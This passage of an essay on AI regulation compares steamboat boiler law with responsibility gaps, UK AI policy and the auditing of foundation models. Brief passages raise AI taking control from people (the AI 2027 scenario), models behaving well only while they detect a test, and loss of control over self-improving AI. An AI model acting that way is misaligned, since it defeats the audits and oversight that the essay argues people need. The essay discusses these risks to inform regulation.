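Harm from AI can also be harder to see. Everyone in Cincinnati could know that the *Moselle* had exploded, but someone wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm may not know that an algorithm was involved, or that it made the same mistake with a thousand others. Ganesh's report treats this as one of the new problems that AI poses, since people who do not know about one another cannot bring a case together or campaign for a change in the law. The report also acknowledges that governments that rely on old policy tools may be limited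 to the kinds of harm those tools already address.

### Who answers for the harm?

A technology can become safer while its victims still have nobody to hold responsible. Vallor and Vierkant address this problem in their paper on responsibility gaps. Anderson did not co-write it, so it should not be read as his view.

Vallor and Vierkant call the knowledge and control conditions "a red herring". Psychological research suggests that people often do not know why they acted as they did, and that bias, hunger or tiredness can affect their choices without their noticing. Vallor and Vierkant accept that some of these findings are contested, but think they are strong enough to cast doubt on the traditional view. People hold one another responsible anyway. On the view Vallor and Vierkant favour, this makes sense because it helps people become more responsible. Someone who faces the anger of a person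 they have hurt can feel ashamed and take more care next time.

For that to work, each must be vulnerable to the other. Vallor and Vierkant illustrate this with a wrong diagnosis. If a clinician makes the mistake and cannot explain it even in hindsight, the patient still knows who has to answer for it. Suppose instead that the patient sent lab results to an autonomous system, and a medical professional only checked samples of its output. The professional works on a team with engineers and data scientists. Nobody on the team has met the patient, and it is unclear which of them should answer for the mistake. But if a single medic had invented, built and deployed the system, that medic would have to answer for it, even without understanding the error any better than the team did. Vallor and Vierkant conclude that the team lacks a person in the right relationship with the patient, and they call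 this the vulnerability gap.

Naming someone as the responsible person does not close the responsibility gap. Vallor and Vierkant describe an airline desk agent facing a stranded passenger. The agent did not cause the problem, knows little more than the passenger does, and has almost no power to fix it. The passenger's anger hurts the agent without improving the situation.

The steamboats fit Vallor and Vierkant's account only in part. The crew were highly vulnerable, since an exploding boiler could kill them too, and in the early years many captains owned a share of the boat. Yet boilers still exploded, and the engineers, whose apprenticeships could be as short as three months, did not understand why. Vallor and Vierkant are explaining what makes responsibility possible, not what prevents accidents, but knowledge did matter for prevention.

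Their account fits better with what the law could do afterwards. A licensed engineer can lose the licence, and an inspector who faces penalties has something at stake when passing a boiler. Vallor and Ganesh make a similar connection in a 2023 chapter, whose abstract Ganesh gives in *Publications*. They describe responsibility as a way of caring for people who are vulnerable to one's power, and use steamboat engineering as one example of how responsibility gaps have pushed societies to create new kinds of responsible agent.

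Regulation can also make a gap worse. According to Ganesh's 2024 report, opponents of British steamboat regulation feared that employers would take less care if they thought an official body had taken over responsibility. The argument was self-interested but reasonable. The radiologist who assumed that a CE mark proved a tool would work on local patients relied on official approval in much the same way. A licensing scheme for AI would therefore have to specify what the hospital is still responsible for. It would also have to give the people it names the power to inspect a system and switch it off. Otherwise, they would be in the same position as the desk agent.

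### How much time is there for trial and error?

People with different views of regulation use the steamboat story. James Madison Institute (2026), a policy brief from a free-market think tank in Florida, uses steamboats and railroads to argue for letting a technology spread before addressing proven harms step by step. It describes the American pattern as "Deployment came first. Measurement followed. Governance caught up." The brief concedes that people were harmed along the way.

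Lindsey (2026), in *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags*, starts from the debate over S.B. 1047, an AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed. The article lists the steamboat acts of 1838, 1852 and 1871 among regulatory efforts that failed to prevent harms. This is harsh on the 1852 act, since explosions fell after it passed, although deaths continued. Lindsey's conclusion is still fairly close to that of Ganesh, Anderson and Vallor, and calls for technical expertise, adaptive frameworks and balanced oversight.

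All of them accept that regulators learn by doing. They disagree about when regulation should start, and the steamboat history alone cannot settle that. The Institute can point to the decline in explosions before 1838. Ganesh, Anderson and Vallor can reply that the first law had to come before the better one, and that each year of delay led to more deaths.

Both sides assume that there is time to learn. The strong act of 1852 came 28 years after the *Aetna* accident and 14 years after the weak act. Some forecasters think AI may leave far less time. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, AI overtakes the best human AI researchers in 2027, and in one of the two endings it takes control from people. Ganesh's report, which describes the situation in March 2023, called human-level AI unlikely within three to five years.

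The scenario could be wrong, but it matters even if it is uncertain. Trial and error also works only if people can still correct their mistakes. After the *Moselle* disaster killed 151 people, Congress could still pass a law. If AI systems took control from people, there might be no government able to replace a weak law with a better one.

Ganesh, Anderson and Vallor could best reply that regulators can follow the steamboat example without waiting for disasters. The Franklin Institute learned by bursting boilers in a quarry, with no passengers at risk. Developers and government auditors can likewise try to provoke dangerous behaviour from an AI system before its release, and a licensing body could refuse a system that fails. Legislation also doesn't always take decades. The Senate had already passed a bill when the *Moselle* exploded, and the act followed that same year. A government that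 expects trouble from AI can have its inspectors and draft law ready. If time is short, governments have more reason to make the first imperfect attempt now.

That seems right but incomplete. The original argument needs little change for harms like missed tumours, but much more for a takeover. A boiler tested in a quarry bursts for the same reasons as one on a river, whereas an AI system that can tell it is being tested may behave well until its release. The auditors would also need to know what to look for. In the years after 1838, Congress was still hearing conflicting theories of why boilers exploded, even though the Franklin Institute had finished its experiments in 1836.

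## How should regulators oversee autonomous and AI systems?

Many rules for automated machines assume that a person is in charge. An autopilot can fly an airliner for hours, but much aviation regulation depends on a pilot who watches for trouble and can take the controls at any time. As machines make more of the decisions, it gets harder to say who is responsible for those decisions. This problem prompted a £3.2 million research project, announced in the University of Edinburgh's *Edinburgh to lead £3.2 million project into the Governance and Regulation* (2020). Anderson joined the project as a co-investigator.

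The project was the Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Governance and Regulation, or TAS node. Subramanian Ramamoorthy, a professor of robot learning at Edinburgh, led it. It ran from November 2020 to April 2024 and involved six universities, according to Horizon's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems*.

### Designing the rules with the machine

Engineers often build a system first and then ask a regulator to approve it. The TAS Governance Node set out to develop governance and systems together. For example, the designers of a drone that flies beyond its operator's sight may have to rebuild it if they learn only after finishing it that it should have recorded why it changed course. Meeting the regulator at the start allows them to collect that evidence from the first flight, and the regulator finds out what evidence is practical to ask for.

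Such drones were one of the TAS Governance Node's three test domains, along with medical screening and diagnosis, and automated systems in social care. Its research had three strands: law and social studies, responsibility and causation, and software tools, including formal methods. All three used design ethnography. The node planned to spend 24 months developing its methods on internal test systems and 18 months trying them with outside partners and regulators. It paid particular attention to how systems fail and how to collect evidence of failure.

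Design Informatics' *UKRI Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Node in Governance and Regulation* lists five of the resulting papers. Two are about software that helps designers of AI vehicles reason about the law, including law that is inconsistent or uncertain. Another is about trust in medical AI. The node also planned case studies that would follow whole systems through the regulatory process. These would have been its most useful evidence for regulators, but the list includes none. The list is incomplete, since it omits the study of medical AI that Anderson wrote with Robin Williams and others.

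That study is the clearest record of Anderson's part in the node's research. Anderson did not co-write any of the five listed papers, and two colleagues, Burkhard Schafer and Lachlan Urquhart, led the legal and social research, according to Edinburgh Law School's *Trustworthy Autonomous Systems Governance and Regulation*. Anderson also supervised Ganesh's steamboat research. Adelard, which had drawn on Anderson's earlier work, was a partner. The TAS Governance Node's *Previous Seminars and events* includes a talk by Adelard's Robin Bloomfield on what AI means for assurance and regulation.

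### Fourteen researchers answer the government

In a 2023 white paper, the UK government proposed that existing regulators apply five broad principles to AI: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the chance to contest a decision and obtain redress. Fourteen researchers from the national programme to which the node belonged, including Anderson, Ramamoorthy and Robin Williams, signed a joint reply, Krook, Downer, Winter and colleagues' *AI regulation* (2023). They did not mark who wrote which answer, so the views in it can be attributed only to the group, not to Anderson in particular.

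The group wanted stronger rules for automated decisions that directly affect someone's life or livelihood. Organisations should tell people not only that they used AI, but also the reasons for the decision, including the factors the algorithm used. Without those reasons, people can hardly challenge the decision.

One of the group's examples is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent welfare recipients false debt notices. It spread a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging makes it look as if they earned $1,000 a fortnight all year and hid that income while on benefits. A notice that showed this calculation would have let the recipient spot the mistake at once.

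Explanations do not help everyone equally, and the group cited research suggesting that differences in people's expertise can worsen results. Explanations also do little for people who never learn that software was involved, and workers who do know may be afraid to challenge their employer. People seeking redress currently rely heavily on data protection rights, which leave each person to bring their own case. Krook and colleagues wanted oversight to rely more on continuous monitoring and independent assurance. For example, an auditor examining 10,000 job applications could find a bias that no single applicant could see.

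They also proposed a central scheme for reporting concerns about AI, modelled on Yellow Card, the UK scheme for reporting problems with medicines and medical devices. It would still rely on somebody noticing the harm, the weakness the group found in individual complaints. But filling in a form is much easier than suing, and a few similar reports could lead to an investigation that helps everyone affected.

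### Rules that can change

The government had asked whether the law should oblige regulators to take account of its five principles. The group agreed that this would strengthen regulators' mandate, but worried that it could stop them adapting as AI changed. They wanted a flexible duty, with exceptions and a timetable for periodic review.

This is a form of adaptive regulation, in which governments plan from the start to revise the rules as they gather evidence about a technology and its uses. A review date ensures that somebody re-examines the rules, but several generations of AI models would appear between reviews held every three years. A serious incident, or a run of reports to the central scheme, could prompt an earlier review.

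Regulators also need staff who can understand the evidence. At a May 2023 workshop held by the researchers' programme, regulators said they were short of technical experts on AI. The problem persisted, and at a parliamentary hearing in February 2026 regulators again called for more money and closer cooperation, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. By then, at least 13 UK regulators had some responsibility for AI.

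### Settling responsibility in advance

The group did not think existing law would allocate responsibility for AI fairly. Responsibility is especially difficult to allocate for foundation models, which are large models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that other companies can adapt to many tasks. Suppose one company trains a model, a second adapts it to summarise medical records, and a hospital configures it for its wards. If a summary leaves out a patient's allergy, the two companies and the hospital can each blame the others.

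Krook and colleagues wanted the parties to settle who is responsible for what before anyone adopts the system. The developer might have to tell the second company about known errors, for example, and the second company might have to test the summaries before selling them. Records kept along the supply chain would let an investigator trace a failure to its source. An independent certifier could check the system when it passes from developer to user, and monitoring would continue afterwards.

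Even good records will sometimes leave the cause unclear. For high-risk systems the group suggested strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if nobody can prove it was careless. It also suggested compulsory insurance and compensation funds like those for oil pollution. A fund could pay the patient without waiting for a court to decide which company in the supply chain was responsible. But if every company paid the same amount into it, careless companies would pay no more than careful ones. It would be better for contributions to rise with the harm a company causes, which would require someone to keep track of that harm.

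### A pass mark for foundation models

For foundation models, the group wanted stricter rules. Before releasing a model, a company would have to document that the model is "safe enough" and describe its training data, performance and likely impact. The model would also have to pass specific tests, and independent auditors would declare that it "IS or IS NOT" in compliance with standard safety thresholds.

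A fixed pass mark is in some tension with the flexible duty the group wanted for regulators. A pass mark is hard to dispute, which matters because the group feared that companies would interpret the government's principles to suit themselves. But a fixed mark can go out of date, and developers may learn to pass the tests without making their models safer.

A regulator can set a pass-or-fail threshold and still revise it over time. In Britain's annual roadworthiness test, a car either passes or fails on the day, and the government updates the test as cars change. An AI regulator could hold every new model to the current threshold and revise it on a timetable. It would also have to decide whether models that passed an older test must take the new one.

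Deciding what the test should cover is harder. A safety case needs a stated use, but a foundation model has no single use. The group recognised this and cited Stanford researchers who recommend testing both the model and the products that others build from it. A hospital would therefore need evidence about its record-summarising tool even if the underlying model had passed.

The regulator must also choose how sure an auditor has to be. Suppose the regulator allows a model to give dangerous help in response to at most 1% of harmful requests. If an auditor tries 100 such requests, a model just over the limit would still refuse them all about 37% of the time, since 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. To cut that chance to 5%, the auditor needs 299 refusals in a row, the smallest n for which 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05. If the limit were one in 10,000, the auditor would need about 30,000. Even then, the result means little if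 real users send different kinds of requests or the model behaves differently when it detects a test. The response sets no threshold or level of confidence.

Some of the group's other advice on foundation models is weak. It wanted the Digital Markets Unit to regulate them, although that unit mainly deals with competition. Its advice on training data relies heavily on material from Snorkel AI, which sells a product for managing such data. The group makes a better case for measuring the computing power developers use for training, though it admits that no standard measure exists yet.

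### The case for a light touch

The government hoped that AI companies would revive the UK's stagnant productivity, and feared that giving them too much responsibility early on would place "undue burdens on businesses". Another reason for caution is that a government may write rules that miss the main harms if it does not yet know how people will use a technology.

Krook and colleagues replied that when responsibility is vague at the start of a supply chain, it becomes vague further down. Competing start-ups have a reason to avoid responsibility, and the businesses that use their models can then avoid it too. This may leave a responsibility gap when someone is hurt. The argument is plausible, but the group did not compare industries or countries with lighter and heavier rules. It had better evidence for its narrower conclusion that audits are needed as well as principles. Rotterdam used an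 algorithm to choose welfare recipients for fraud investigations. Its maker, Accenture, had said the system aimed to respect equality and diversity, but it was biased against people who did not speak Dutch.

Heavier rules may reduce access to AI. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research finding that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US, and 11% in the EU. The EU has a general AI law and the UK does not, so the four-percentage-point difference gives a very rough idea of such a law's possible effect. The UK's 7% must have causes other than a general AI law.

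### UK policy since 2023

The UK still had no dedicated AI law in early December 2026. Rishi Sunak's government had set up what is now the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, but companies cooperate with it voluntarily. Labour then came to power promising legislation on the most advanced models. In January 2025, the *AI Opportunities Action Plan* still called for a "proportionate, flexible regulatory approach". A witness later told a parliamentary inquiry that a promised consultation on a bill had been delayed.

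That inquiry produced the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* in September 2026. The committee of MPs and peers found that AI developers can too easily pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to prevent harm. It called for an AI bill and a new regulator. The committee's announcement, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), adds that a "human in the loop" does not by itself make human involvement meaningful. For example, hospital staff may lack the time or information to check an AI tool's output.

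| | Krook and colleagues, 2023 | Joint Committee on Human Rights, September 2026 | Government, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who oversees AI | Existing regulators, better coordinated, with the Digital Markets Unit for foundation models | A single new regulator | Existing specialist regulators |
| Reporting problems | A central scheme like Yellow Card | The new regulator acts as a central contact point | Developers report incidents quickly, under a proposed international agreement |
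| Supply chain | Parties settle responsibility before adoption | Legal duties at every stage, depending on role and risk | No general duties yet |
| Before release or use | Documents, set tests and outside audit | Prior approval for high-risk systems | Independent experts check how developers manage risk, under the same proposed agreement |

The committee's plan resembles the 2023 response in several ways, but this does not show that the response influenced it. The committee received more than 70 written submissions. One signatory of the 2023 response, Sarvapali Ramchurn, contributed to Kiden, Yazdanpanah and colleagues' *RAi UK Submission in response to the Call for Evidence* (2025), but Anderson did not.

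Ministers were less keen on a bill. Breese reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, did not want to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Days later, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary". He recalled that early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until Britain appointed inspectors in 1833. This supports the 2023 group's point about staffing, but the inspectors also needed laws to enforce.

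The government did seek some new powers through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith reported in October that ministers had tabled a clause that would let them inspect AI companies and require the companies to test their models. The clause could apply, for example, to developers whose models are critical to an energy company or data centre. Prime Minister Andy Burnham later acknowledged that the bill does not fully address the wider problems of AI, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

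Burnham set out a broader plan to MPs on 30 November. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes four aims: human control of AI, openness about risks, independent checks, and AI that does good. Burnham hopes the G20 countries will agree to these aims in a "Manchester Compact" at their summit in November 2027. Asked about an AI bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. Business Quarter found no timetable for a bill.

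Britain has good reason to seek international agreement, because companies based abroad build the most advanced models and it has limited influence over them on its own. But Parliament does not need to wait for the G20 before it sets up a reporting scheme, requires British employers to explain automated decisions or settles who pays when a hospital's AI tool harms a patient. Burnham also accepted that governments might have to start introducing safeguards before the summit.

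### Risks before release

Burnham was mainly concerned that people could lose control of AI that helps build its successors. Anderson has made no known public statement of his own on loss of control or catastrophic AI risk. The 2023 group did urge the government to heed Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who had warned that competition was pushing companies to release models without enough checks.

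The group's answer was to check models before release, which may be too late for the danger Burnham described. Byrne's transcript, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), records Burnham reading MPs a letter from the AI Security Institute. The institute warned that companies already use AI to build their next models, and that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. A company could use a model this way for months before releasing it, or never release it.

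An audit would therefore have to cover models that a company uses only internally. Burnham suggested that independent experts might work inside AI companies, where they could see such models. The Joint Committee on Human Rights had found in September that UK regulators lacked the power to test AI systems before release or to block the release of any that posed an unacceptable risk.
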